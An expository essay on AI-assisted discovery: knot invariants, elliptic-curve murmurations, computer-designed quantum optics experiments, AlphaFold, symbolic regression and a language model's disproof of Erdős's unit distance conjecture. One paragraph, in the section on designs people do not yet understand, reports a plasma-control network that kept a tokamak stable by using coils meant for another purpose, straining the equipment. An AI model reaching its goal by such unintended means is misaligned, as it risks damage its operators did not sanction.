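The proof explains the pattern using an older theorem, by Gordon and Litherland, for computing a knot's signature from any surface that spans the knot. The signature differs from half the slope of the surface's edge by no more than the surface's complexity. Davies and colleagues showed how to build a surface whose edge closely follows the natural slope and whose complexity is at most a constant times vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³.

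They could then apply the idea to a different problem. Topologists make new three-dimensional spaces by removing a tube around a knot and gluing it back with a different twist, labelling each twist with a fraction. Nearly all these spaces are hyperbolic. The theorem implies that the fractions for the exceptions lie near −2σ, where σ is the knot's signature, within a margin that depends on the knot's geometry. For one well-studied knot with signature −8, the exceptional fractions are 16, 17, 18, 18½, 19 and 20, close to both −2σ = 16 and −slope ≈ 18.2. Apparently nobody had noticed this clustering before.

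### Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials

The other result of Davies and colleagues concerns Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which appear in the mathematics of symmetry. Each polynomial belongs to a pair of permutations, or reorderings of a list. A conjecture then 40 years old held that one can compute the polynomial from an unlabeled graph of the permutations between the two. These graphs can have 362,880 nodes, which makes it hard to develop intuition about them.

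A network predicted the polynomials fairly well from the graphs, and much better when the researchers gave it a particular part of each graph. When they examined which edges influenced the predictions, they found unexpectedly many swaps involving the first or last position in the list, although the network had never received the labels that identify these swaps. This led the mathematicians to split each graph into a hypercube and a smaller graph of the original kind, and they proved a formula for the polynomial in terms of the two pieces.

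A graph can have many such splittings, and the theorem guarantees the right answer for only one of them. After checking about three million cases, the researchers conjectured that every splitting gives the right answer. If that is true, the older conjecture is also true for permutations.

### Davis's critique

DeepMind (2021) said its researchers guided the Oxford mathematician Marc Lackenby to the natural slope. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) that such descriptions greatly exaggerate the role of AI. He divides the knot project into 11 steps and credits machine learning with two of them, showing that the signature was predictable and narrowing the inputs to three. He also thinks that a network with about 200,000 parameters was a strange choice for a dozen inputs and a simple formula, and that ordinary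 statistics would probably have been enough.

Most of this criticism is right. The network did not produce the slope, the conjecture, the counterexamples or the proof, and once the slope had been defined, a straight line was as accurate as the network. But the case for ordinary statistics is easier to make in hindsight. Because the slope is not a linear function of λ and μ, a plain linear regression on the original inputs could have missed much of the pattern, whereas the network could be trained without guessing the formula. A support vector machine, which Davis also suggests, could have handled the nonlinearity. The network may also have helped the mathematicians repair the conjecture, because the injectivity radius was among the next most influential inputs, though the twisted knots could have led them to it anyway.

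Davis accepts that the network did more in the Kazhdan–Lusztig work, where the inputs were enormous and the important edges surprised the experts. Even there, the experts designed the network around known algorithms and chose which versions of the graph to try.

Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding intuition", because no teacher builds a student's intuition by reporting that a pattern holds in some percentage of cases and depends mostly on three features. Geordie Williamson, the mathematician on the Kazhdan–Lusztig project, is more favourable. In *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023), he says deep learning is most useful for the intuitive parts of the work, such as spotting patterns and deciding where counterexamples might be. By intuition, Davis seems to mean a feeling for why something is true, while Williamson seems to mean a sense of where to look. The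 network gave the knot theorists only a sense of where to look. They had to work out for themselves why the pattern held, which is probably why they understood it so well.

### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is given by a cubic equation such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists want to know which of its solutions are whole numbers or fractions. The curve's rank measures how plentiful these solutions are. It is 0 if there are finitely many and positive if there are infinitely many. No method has been proven to compute the rank of every curve.

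One source of clues is to count solutions modulo a prime p. This means letting x and y run from 0 to p − 1 and asking only that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by p. Take p = 3 in the equation above. The right side is divisible by 3 for every x, and the left side is divisible by 3 when y is 0 or 2, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 solutions. Mathematicians add one more "at infinity", which makes 7. The Frobenius trace compares this count with p + 1:

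aₚ(E) = p + 1 − (number of solutions)

Here the trace is 4 − 7 = −3. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions modulo primes, so their traces tend to be more negative. This curve has rank 1, and the running total of its traces is negative at every prime up to 97.

In 2022 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov kept the prime fixed and averaged over many curves. They grouped the curves by conductor, a whole number that measures a curve's complexity. In the notation of He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, S(ε, I) is the set of curves whose conductor lies in an interval I and whose rank is even (ε = 0) or odd (ε = 1), with curves that share all their traces counted once. The average is

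m(p) = (1/|S(ε, I)|) · Σ aₚ(E), summed over all E in S(ε, I)

For conductors from 200 to 400 there are 256 entries of even rank and 190 of odd rank. Some of the averages are:

| Prime p | Even rank | Odd rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.266 | −0.605 |
| 13 | 0.770 | −2.263 |
| 29 | 0.039 | −0.974 |
| 47 | −1.148 | 0.332 |
| 53 | −1.484 | 1.505 |
| 97 | 0.703 | −1.789 |

On average, the odd-rank curves have more solutions than the even-rank ones at p = 13, as one would expect, but fewer at p = 53 and more again by p = 97. In larger families, the two averages form waves that roughly mirror each other. The peaks and crossings stay in the same places relative to the conductor in families with conductors from 5,000 to 10,000 and from 20,000 to 40,000, although these families share no curves. The plots look like flocks of starlings, so the pattern is called "murmurations."

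The discoverers came across the waves by accident, while trying to understand why a classifier worked so well. They had trained a logistic regression classifier to predict a curve's rank from its traces, and it distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with about 96 per cent precision. To find out why, they tried principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. This separated the curves by rank without being given the ranks, and the weights it assigned to successive primes rose and fell in a wave. The classifier's success also suggested that the groups had different centres. A group's centre is its list of average traces, so they plotted those averages.

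Experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer, who founded this line of research, could have seen the pattern in their own 1950s data. Nobody had thought to take that average. More complex methods of interpreting neural networks were less useful, because their output mostly reflected formulas that number theorists already knew were related to rank.

### What mathematicians have proved about murmurations

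Nina Zubrilina gave the first proof in *Murmurations* (2023). It covers modular forms, a much larger family of objects that includes a counterpart for each elliptic curve. Each form has a root number of +1 or −1, which for elliptic curves is believed to match even or odd rank. Zubrilina multiplied each trace by the root number and averaged over forms of similar conductor, using only conductors with no repeated prime factor. The average approaches an explicit function of y, the prime divided by the conductor scale.

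The proof also explains the wave. For the forms related to elliptic curves, called weight 2, a tool known as a trace formula splits the average into positive terms and one negative term. At first the positive part grows like √y and the negative part like y. The square root is larger when y is small, so the average starts out positive, and then the negative term catches up. But an extra positive term appears each time y passes 1/4, 1, 9/4 and so on, and pushes the average up again. For conductors between X and 2X, with y = p/X, the first stretch of the curve is

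6.39√y − 11.35y, for y up to 1/4

It peaks at about 0.9 when y is near 0.08. Someone who knows this argument can sketch the start of the wave without any data, which is close to what de Regt and Dieks mean by understanding a theory.

The proof doesn't explain the original observation, because elliptic curves are a very sparse subset of these forms and their wave has a different shape. A rough comparison with the table above shows the mismatch. At p = 47, where y = 47/200, the formula gives about +0.4, while combining the table's two averages, with the sign of the odd-rank one reversed, gives about −0.8.

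Mathematicians have since proved versions for several other families. In *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, Sawin and Sutherland (2025) came closer to the original problem by studying elliptic curves sorted by the size of their coefficients. The waves had seemed to vanish under this ordering, but they return if one compares each prime with each curve's own conductor. Sawin and Sutherland conjecture an exact formula that fits the data well, and they prove a related statement that uses numbers without small prime factors instead of primes. For curves sorted by conductor, they call the prospects of even a partial proof "grim", since almost no statistical results exist for that ordering.

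In *Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation*, Hua and Mok (2026) extended Zubrilina's theorem to powers of primes, which follow the same curve if one plots pᵏ at position pᵏ/X. The theory had begun with a classifier, and they used their result to choose extra inputs for a classifier of elliptic curves, which raised its accuracy at predicting root numbers by 0.74 percentage points. According to Yang-Hui He's *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the original conductor-ordered pattern was still unproved in November 2026.

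### The Birch test

Yang-Hui He and other participants in a 2023 workshop in Cambridge proposed a standard for discoveries of this kind and named it after the mathematician Bryan Birch. He (2024), in *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery*, gives three conditions:

- *Automatic*: the AI finds the pattern without human intervention.
- *Interpretable*: the result is as precise as a conjecture from a human colleague.
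- *Non-trivial*: it is hard and interesting enough that experts will work on it.

The second condition rules out networks that only predict well. Accuracy without interpretation is not mathematics, according to He. Some networks compute a property of certain geometric shapes with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy, but nobody has extracted a formula from them.

The knot theorem is interpretable, but in He's view it fails the non-triviality condition because its discoverers could easily prove it. It is clearly not automatic either, since mathematicians chose the invariants and invented the slope. Murmurations are interpretable and non-trivial, but not automatic, because people examined the classifier and decided what to average. *Mathematics* (2025) sets an even stricter condition for automaticity, under which people may not choose the data, the literature or the algorithm.

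The test measures a machine's independence reasonably well, but it measures what people learn poorly. The knot theorem scores lower because it has a proof, even though the proof explains the pattern. Murmurations fail the test because people intervened, but the researchers noticed them through that intervention.

So far, experts have judged whether a conjecture is non-trivial. Das (2026), in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, tries to automate that judgement for conjectures about twin primes generated by a program called HypothesiX. Das proposes scoring each new conjecture by its statistical distance from a cluster of known ones. This may identify unusual conjectures, but they can easily be dull.

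### After language models began proving theorems

In these projects the machine could find a pattern but do no more. In a 2024 review, He still thought theorists were in no danger of losing their jobs in the foreseeable future, but by late 2026 He was calling that review "grossly outdated". On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with numerical answers, the best models' scores rose from roughly zero in April 2025 to about 90 per cent by the summer of 2026. Language models also began settling open problems, including Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, with results ranging from Fields Medal level to wrong.

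People now usually pose the question and the machine writes the proof, which is almost the reverse of the division of labour in the knot project. Yang-Hui He notes that several of these results are automatic, interpretable and non-trivial. But they answer questions people had already asked, and he knows of no major AI-generated conjecture that passes the Birch test.

Language models also change when mathematicians learn why a theorem holds. Lackenby and his colleagues had to find the right surface before they could prove their theorem, so they knew why it held as soon as they had proved it. A team that found the same correlation today could give it to a language model and might get a correct proof within days. The proof would contain the surface, but someone would still have to read it and recognise that the surface was the idea worth keeping.

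## New intuitions in chemistry and physics

Chemists and physicists can seldom prove an idea the way the knot theorists did, but they have also learned from what machines find. The clearest case comes from quantum optics, where a program designed an experiment that its author had thought impossible. Physicists worked out the principle behind it and now use that principle without the program. In chemistry, attempts to extract rules of thumb from data have mostly recovered rules chemists already had. Some theoretical chemists worry that their field is moving away from understanding as prediction becomes more accurate, and AlphaFold is a good test of that worry.

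### What chemists mean by intuition

Chemical intuition is a stock of rules that let a chemist guess how a substance will behave without calculating anything. One of the best-known rules uses electronegativity, Linus Pauling's measure of how strongly an atom attracts the electrons it shares in a bond. Fluorine has a higher electronegativity than hydrogen, so a chemist can tell that the fluorine end of hydrogen fluoride carries a slight negative charge. Chemists also guess from an element's position in the periodic table. Silicon sits below carbon, so silicon compounds often resemble carbon compounds.

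These rules are less reliable under unfamiliar conditions. *Simulation vs. Understanding* (Hoffmann and Malrieu, 2020) describes how the group of Roald Hoffmann, a Nobel Prize-winning theoretical chemist, tried to predict the crystal structure of silane (SiH₄) under more than a million atmospheres of pressure. The group chose about 13 candidate structures by analogy, including one borrowed from a tin compound, and refined them with a standard quantum-mechanical program. In their best structure, hydrogen atoms linked each silicon atom to eight others.

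Soon afterwards Chris Pickard and Richard Needs found a more stable structure with a program that placed the atoms at random, discarded the hopeless arrangements and refined the rest. Hoffmann's group has since compared its intuition with several such programs. The programs have always done at least as well, and the group now uses them too.

The search program found the structure, but the chemists explained why it was stable. They recognised its hydrogen bridges from diborane, a small molecule in which a single pair of electrons holds three atoms together. Hoffmann and Malrieu regard this division of labour as natural, with the computer finding the best structure and a person teaching why it is the best. Machine learning could take over some of the teaching if its models were in a form chemists could read.

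### Candidate rules from readable models

In *Scientific intuition inspired by machine learning generated hypotheses* (2020), Friederich, Krenn and colleagues tried to build such models. They started from databases of molecules with computed properties and treated each molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. A program listed the small fragments that occur in these graphs and recorded which ones each molecule contains.

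They then trained a model by gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees:

F(x) = c₀ + w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + …

Here x is the list of fragments in a molecule, c₀ is the average value of the property, and each tree h predicts the error that the earlier trees left. The weights w control how much each tree counts. Suppose the average is 2, but molecules with a certain fragment average 1. The first tree can split the molecules by whether they have that fragment and lower the prediction for those that do. The second tree can use another fragment to account for some of the remaining error, and so on.

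Finally, the program ranks the fragments by how much they improve the predictions and turns the top ones into statements of the form "this fragment raises (or lowers) this property by this amount". It also combines fragments with logical operations such as "and", because two fragments may matter only when both are present. A chemist can read these statements directly, unlike the activations inside a neural network.

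Most of the rules were familiar:

| Property | Fragment | Effect | Already known? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference for water over octanol, an oily alcohol | Carbonyl group (C=O) | Raises it | Yes |
| Energy of the highest filled orbital | Amine group (NH₂) | Raises it | Yes |
| Energy of the highest filled orbital | Nitrile group (C≡N) | Lowers it | Yes |
| Gap between the highest filled and lowest empty orbitals | Silole ring, which contains silicon | Narrows it | Unusual |
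| Singlet–triplet gap | Triarylamine group | Narrows it | Yes |
| Singlet–triplet gap | Bridge of alternating single and double bonds | Widens it | Less known |

Friederich and colleagues looked in textbooks and on Wikipedia for nine fragments that affected the energy of the highest filled orbital, and found five. This is good evidence that the method works, since nobody had given the program any chemical rules. It also means chemists learned little from most of the fragments.

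The last row is more interesting. Some materials for phone and television displays need a small gap between two kinds of excited state, called singlet and triplet, so that energy stuck in the triplet state can still come out as light. Designers usually get a small gap by twisting two parts of the molecule to nearly a right angle, which keeps certain orbitals apart. Friederich and colleagues expect a bridge of alternating bonds to widen the gap, because it holds the two parts flat and lets the orbitals interact. A chemist who accepts this can predict that other rigid, flat bridges will also widen the gap, including ones that aren't in the database. The chemists came up with this explanation themselves, as the program had found only the correlation.

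The rules are hypotheses about computed molecules. A fragment might rank highly only because it often occurs alongside something else that matters. Friederich and colleagues proposed checking this by changing one fragment at a time and repeating the calculation, but left that to later work. A laboratory test would also require making the molecules, which can be a serious obstacle. The Harvard Clean Energy Project, which supplied one of the databases, encountered this problem after calculating the properties of more than three million candidate materials for solar cells. According to Hoffmann and Malrieu, the project had not initially considered how hard the molecules would be to synthesise.

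Hoffmann and Malrieu searched the literature for cases where machine learning had taught chemists something new, and found two they considered free of hype. In one, Tim Mueller, Eric Johlin and Jeffrey Grossman used a program to look for the structures that trap electric charge in a form of silicon used in industry. The program identified places where one hydrogen atom is bound to two silicon atoms. The researchers said they had not previously thought these bonds were a likely cause. Theorists can now try to explain why the bonds trap charge.

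### Entanglement by path identity

Two particles are entangled if their joint state can't be described by giving each particle its own state. Mario Krenn explains the dimension of entanglement with colours. In two-dimensional entanglement, a pair of photons might both be red or both be green. In three dimensions, they might also both be blue. Physicists usually make such pairs by shining a laser into a special crystal, which occasionally turns one laser photon into two. They then send the photons through beam splitters, holograms and other devices.

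It is hard to guess which arrangement of devices will produce a particular quantum state. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) gives an example in which an experimenter has 120 options for each of 15 elements, which makes about 10³¹ arrangements. Krenn therefore wrote a program called Melvin while he was Anton Zeilinger's doctoral student. It does inverse design, which means starting from a desired property and searching for something that has it. Melvin puts devices together at random on a virtual table, calculates the resulting state and reports any arrangement that meets the target. It checks quick criteria first to rule out bad designs, and it adds useful arrangements to its toolbox to build on.

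One of its first successes was a design for this state of three photons:

(|0,0,0⟩ + |1,1,1⟩ + |2,2,2⟩)/√3

Each number labels one of a photon's three possible states. If a measurement finds one photon in state 2, the other two will also be in state 2. Melvin found the design in about five hours of processor time, and experimenters took more than three years to build it.

In 2014 Krenn gave the program Melvin two crystals, each able to make a pair of photons with three-dimensional entanglement. He assumed it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but a week later he found that it had reported a state with 10. Krenn says in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that it took a few days of discussion with Zeilinger to understand how it had done this. Melvin had rediscovered a trick that Leonard Mandel's group had used in a famous 1991 experiment, which Krenn had not known about.

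In Mandel's experiment, a laser drives two crystals so weakly that usually only one pair of photons appears. The first crystal sends its photons along paths a and b, and the second sends them along c and d. The experimenters line up b with d, so that one photon travels the same path whichever crystal made it. Nothing then records which crystal the pair came from, and the two possibilities combine:

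(|a⟩ + |c⟩)|d⟩/√2

One photon is in path d, and the other is in a superposition of paths a and c. Physicists had used this for imaging and spectroscopy, but not to create entanglement.

Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016), in *Entanglement by Path Identity*, turned the trick into a general method. Their simplest example with four photons uses four crystals:

| Crystal | Polarisation of both photons | Paths |
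| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Horizontal | a and c |
| 2 | Horizontal | b and d |
| 3 | Vertical | c and d |
| 4 | Vertical | a and b |

Suppose that two crystals each emit a pair, and that the experimenter keeps only the events with one photon in every path. Crystals 1 and 2 together fill all four paths, and so do 3 and 4. No other combination does. Crystals 1 and 3, for example, put two photons in path c and none in b. The four photons must therefore be all horizontal or all vertical, and since nothing records which pair of crystals fired, the result is an entangled state:

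(|H,H,H,H⟩ + |V,V,V,V⟩)/√2

None of the crystals produces entangled photons by itself. Anyone who understands the setup can change it and predict the result without a computer, which is what de Regt and Dieks mean by an intelligible theory. Adding crystals gives entanglement among more photons or in more dimensions. A common laboratory source of entangled pairs, two crystals placed one behind the other, turned out to be a simple case of the same principle. *Entanglement by Path Identity* describes only designs, but *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) reports a laboratory demonstration.

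Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that "none of the co-authors invented the theoretical idea of the paper". This seems a little generous to the program. Melvin found one arrangement that used the trick, but Krenn and his colleagues identified the trick, separated it from the details of that arrangement and saw that it would work for many other states. But they probably wouldn't have looked there if the program hadn't exceeded the limit.

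The idea led to a connection with graph theory. If one draws each path as a point and each crystal as a line joining two points, a set of crystals that puts one photon in every path is a set of lines that touches every point exactly once. Graph theorists call this a perfect matching. Krenn's group noticed the connection when they counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked these numbers up in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and found that they matched a sequence from graph theory. Physicists have since used graph theory to predict new kinds of interference between photons, and several laboratories have observed them. Newer design programs also represent experiments as graphs, so what people learned from one program helped them build the next.

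### Rules that contradicted laboratory practice

Friederich and colleagues also applied their method to optical experiments, and here it produced rules that were new. They represented each experiment as a graph of devices and trained a model to predict the amount of entanglement among three photons:

n = log₂(d₁d₂d₃)

Each d is the number of dimensions in which one photon is entangled with the rest. For the three-photon state above, every d is 3 and n is about 4.8.

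The two features that lowered n the most were central parts of experiments that had already worked in the laboratory. In one, the outputs of two crystals go straight into the same beam splitter. Both crystals use the same three states, say 0, 1 and 2, so mixing them makes it hard to get more than three later. Shifting one set by three first, to 3, 4 and 5, gives six states to work with. The model had ranked such shifts among the most helpful features. A combined rule showed that shifting down works as well as shifting up.

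The other harmful feature sends one photon from a crystal directly to a detector. Experimenters like this because it lets them ignore events in which one crystal emits two pairs. But that photon never mixes with anything, so its entanglement can't exceed three dimensions.

These rules are more convincing than the chemical ones, because physicists can calculate the states reliably and a simple count of the available states explains each rule. But the rules don't show that the earlier experimenters made a mistake, since an experiment with less entanglement can be much easier to build.

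### Designs that people do not yet understand

People do not yet understand everything these programs have found. In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published computer-designed gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers and mirrors to sense tiny distortions of space. Nobody has built one, but in simulations many of the designs were more sensitive than the best human plans for the next generation of detectors. The physicists could explain some of the designs but not others, and they put 50 online for anyone to study. The unexplained designs are only past the first of the four steps from machine to person, because the program has found something but no one can yet say what the idea is.

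An explanation would also help engineers decide whether to trust a design. Dharna and colleagues describe a neural network that DeepMind trained to control the hot plasma in a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines plasma with magnets. The network amazed the Swiss physicists who ran the machine by keeping the plasma stable. But it did so with coils meant for another purpose, which put the equipment under mechanical strain. The physicists agreed that this was a new strategy and asked DeepMind not to use it again. A program may get a surprising result because people missed an idea or because the simulation left something out, and engineers can't tell which from the score alone.

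### The argument that prediction is not understanding

Hoffmann and Jean-Paul Malrieu, a quantum chemist in Toulouse, doubt that better predictions will give their field better ideas. One can reconstruct their argument in five steps:

1. To understand a property is to know which physical effects produce it and roughly how much each contributes. Hoffmann and Malrieu use the example of drying a towel. Someone who knows the effects of wringing, wind and sunshine can work out what will change on a freezing day.
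2. A person who understands a property can therefore say roughly what a reliable calculation will give before running it.
3. A program can supply an accurate number without giving anyone this ability. Suppose a chemist calculates a molecule's dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly its charge is spread. A colleague asks whether it would rise or fall if a nitro group (NO₂) replaced one hydrogen atom. A chemist who has to go back to the computer to find out does not understand the molecule.
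4. More accuracy doesn't solve this and can make it worse. The chemist Robert Mulliken observed that as calculations improved, "the concepts tended to vanish into thin air". After a very exact calculation, theorists often have to return to a cruder model to explain the result.
5. A field that values only accurate numbers will therefore stop producing explanations. Hoffmann and Malrieu fear that quantum chemistry would become "a fancy spectrometer", an instrument that other scientists consult for values.

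The third step is hard to dispute, and it doesn't depend on machine learning. A program that solves the correct equations of quantum mechanics can leave people just as ignorant. The Max-Planck-Institut für Kohlenforschung's *100 years of quantum chemistry* (2025) quotes a chemist who recalls that in 2013 it became possible to calculate an entire protein by quantum-chemical methods. The chemist calls this a milestone but says it taught them nothing new about the protein.

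The fifth step is weaker, because people can ask for explanations as well as numbers. Hoffmann and Malrieu accept this in the last part of their essay, noting that experimenters regularly ask theorists to say what is going on in a molecule. They think theory will survive if this demand is strong enough, but they expect some of the explanations to be stories added afterwards to please the person asking. They say their own best work alternated between calculation and theory. A calculation gave a puzzling number, they thought of a reason, and the reason suggested the next calculation.

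Hoffmann and Malrieu also claim that the computer understands nothing of chemistry, which was easier to believe in 2020. A current language model can usually answer the question about the nitro group in seconds and give a reason, so by their own test it would get some credit for understanding. Their main concern remains, because a chemist who asks a language model every time still can't answer without it.

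### AlphaFold as a test case

There are at least three questions about how proteins fold. What shape does a given chain of amino acids fold into? Which forces make that shape the stable one? And how does the chain reach that shape, often in a fraction of a second, when it could form an astronomical number of others?

AlphaFold mainly answers the first question. It learned from folded structures that experimenters had determined and from the sequences of related proteins. If two positions in a family of proteins tend to mutate together, they are probably in contact in the folded shape. With enough such clues, the network can predict the final shape without following the chain as it folds. Its output therefore doesn't include the order in which the parts come together, how long they take or how much each force contributes. A biologist who has looked at thousands of its predictions still can't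 sketch the shape that an unfamiliar sequence will fold into, so by Hoffmann's test AlphaFold doesn't pass on understanding.

Krenn and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their 2022 review. They called AlphaFold an oracle but added that it might help people gain understanding later. Its success has already shown that known structures and evolutionary records contain enough information to determine the shapes of most proteins. It has also given theorists an enormous collection of likely final shapes that any explanation of folding has to fit.

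The second of the two good examples that Hoffmann and Malrieu found used a much smaller model than AlphaFold. A team led by Brandt trained it on the positions of atoms in moving proteins to recognise which of several states a protein was in, then examined which distances and angles it relied on. For lysozyme, an enzyme that opens and closes like a hinge, this revealed a mechanism that other researchers had only recently found with considerable effort. Brandt's team learned about motion because their model used quantities that chemists can interpret and their data showed proteins moving, whereas AlphaFold was trained mostly on static structures.

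### Getting from a prediction to a law

Defenders of machine prediction can reply that understanding often comes after prediction. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* divides the history of physics into three rough stages. In the first, ancient astronomers such as the Mayans predicted eclipses from repeating cycles. In the second, Kepler and Planck found formulas that fitted the data. In the third, physicists found principles from which such formulas follow. On this view, AlphaFold's lack of a theory is no worse than the Mayans' lack of one.

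But the paper's main claim is that AI has gone through these stages in reverse. Early programs produced explicit formulas, while the most successful recent ones are networks that only predict. The paper also cites the philosopher Mario Bunge, who held that a theory relating only inputs to outputs has no "conceptual handles" for critics to question. If Kepler's formula fails, astronomers can ask which part of it is wrong, whereas developers can retrain a failed network without learning anything from the failure. The history is therefore encouraging only if someone turns the networks' predictions into a theory.

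*Harvesting Chemical Understanding with Machine Learning and Quantum Computers* (2023) maintains that chemists can do this with machine learning. One technique that automates part of the work is symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula instead of adjusting the weights of a network. It tries many combinations of variables and operations and looks for one that makes this sum small:

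error + λ × length

The error measures how badly the formula fits the data, the length is the number of symbols in the formula, and the user chooses λ to set how much simplicity matters. Without the length term, the program could fit the data perfectly with a huge formula that nobody could use.

Kepler's third law shows what a good result looks like. Let a be a planet's average distance from the Sun, compared with the Earth's, and let T be the length of its year in Earth years:

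| Planet | a | T | a³ | T² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 141 | 141 |

The formula T² = a³ is short and fits all three planets. It also lets a person reason about new cases. For example, a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth takes eight years to complete an orbit. However, the formula doesn't explain why planets move this way, and nobody could until Newton.

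Researchers can apply symbolic regression to a trained network as well as to raw data. Krenn and colleagues describe a project in which researchers trained a network to predict the motions of planets and moons from 30 years of real observations. A symbolic regression program called PySR then searched for a formula that matched what the network had learned, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. The method also correctly inferred the bodies' masses. The knot theorists did roughly the same thing by hand when they replaced their network with the natural slope.

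Recovering a known law is weaker evidence than it looks. The gravitation project had to assume several symmetries and other physical laws in advance, and Krenn and colleagues warn that people who know the answer can build hints into the program without realising it. Some results are new, such as a candidate formula, mentioned in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, for estimating the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. But the paper describes no new mathematical framework from AI comparable to calculus or field theory. Symbolic regression can give physicists a law like Kepler's, but they still have to find the principle behind it.

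### Subjects that may have no simple theory

Symbolic regression can succeed only if there is a short formula to find, and some subjects may not have one. Planetary motion is simple because one force matters far more than the others. A protein's shape depends on thousands of weak attractions and repulsions that nearly cancel, so small errors in a simplified account can change the answer. Nobody has extracted a short theory of folding from AlphaFold, but that may be because no such theory can predict shapes accurately, rather than because of a flaw in AlphaFold.

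Hoffmann and Malrieu argue that this possibility is no reason to stop looking. They say scientists should still identify the basic physics and weigh the different effects, and that if one person can't find a pattern in the complexity, someone else may find one later. They give two examples from chemistry, Lars Onsager and Robert Woodward, who they say did what had seemed unimaginable.

That is a reason for hope, though it doesn't show that every subject has a simple theory. But their own definition of understanding doesn't require one. Someone can understand how a towel dries without an equation if they know which factors matter and roughly how much. Biochemists already understand some things about proteins this way. They know, for example, that oily amino acids tend to end up on the inside, away from water. They can't predict a protein's shape from this, but they can guess that a mutation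 that puts an electrically charged amino acid in the middle will probably do damage. In subjects like this, people may have to rely on machines for the exact answer, but they can still learn rules for predicting roughly what will happen.

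## Counterexamples found by AI and what mathematicians learned from them

A counterexample is one case that shows a general claim to be false. In 2026, mathematicians learned much more than that from two counterexamples found by language models. The first settled a question about distances between points that Paul Erdős had asked in 1946. Within days, four mathematicians used its main idea to disprove another well-known conjecture, mostly by their own efforts. The second refuted the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, with a formula that looked like an enormous coincidence until people worked out where it came from.

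### Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly 1 apart among n points in a plane. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found more pairs in the same grid by choosing a different distance as the unit.

A point well inside the grid has four neighbours at distance 1 and eight at distance √5. A step of 1 across and 2 up has length √(1² + 2²) = √5, and so do the seven other steps made by swapping the two numbers, reversing their signs, or both. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 turns these eight distances into 1.

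To find distances that occur even more often, think of the point a across and b up as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Numbers of this kind factor into primes much as whole numbers do, but some ordinary primes break up further. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, a step of length √65. Using the other factor of 13 gives 8 − i, which also has length √65. Each further prime of this type doubles the number of steps. In a grid of 100 by 100 points, the counts are:

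| Distance used as the unit | Neighbours of a point well inside the grid | Pairs at that distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 19,800 |
| √5 | 8 | 38,808 |
| √65 (5 × 13) | 16 | 72,144 |
| √1105 (5 × 13 × 17) | 32 | 98,176 |

The next prime of this type is 29. Including it would make the distance about 179, which is longer than the grid's diagonal, so the grid has to grow before the next doubling. The method therefore gains slowly. It gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, and C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows.

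Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was about n^(4/3).

### A sequence of larger number systems

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the conjecture. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The proof gives infinitely many arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a positive number that stays the same as n grows.

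Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, a + bi, while the model kept a fixed set of primes and used larger and larger number systems. For example, the numbers a + b√2 + ci + di√2 are one step up from a + bi and take four whole numbers to describe instead of two. One can enlarge the system this way without limit.

In a well-chosen large number system, a single prime breaks into many factors, which come in pairs like 2 + i and 2 − i. If there are f pairs, there are 2^f ways to take one factor from each, and different choices lead to different steps. The number of steps can therefore grow exponentially in f without any new primes.

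Choosing the points is harder because numbers like a + b√2 crowd together instead of forming a grid. The construction places each number in a space with f complex coordinates, where the numbers form a grid. It keeps only the points inside a bounded region of that space, then uses one coordinate of each as a point in the plane. Every step has length 1 in each coordinate, so it also has length 1 in the plane.

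The number of points also grows exponentially with f, so the exponent doesn't fall back to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising f by one multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of steps by 2. There are then n = 1000^f points, each with about 2^f neighbours at distance 1. Since 2 is about 1000^0.1, each point has about n^0.1 neighbours, so there are roughly n^1.1 pairs however large f becomes.

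Larger systems also bring losses, because some choices of factors don't correspond to any number in the system and the high-dimensional grid can get sparser. These losses would cancel the gain if they grew too fast. Number theorists already knew, from a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, how to build infinite sequences of number systems in which the losses grow slowly enough. Hardly anyone had expected those sequences to help with a problem about points in a plane.

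### The simplified proof

Nine mathematicians then made the model's proof easier to learn from. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter and slightly more general version, followed by comments from each of them.

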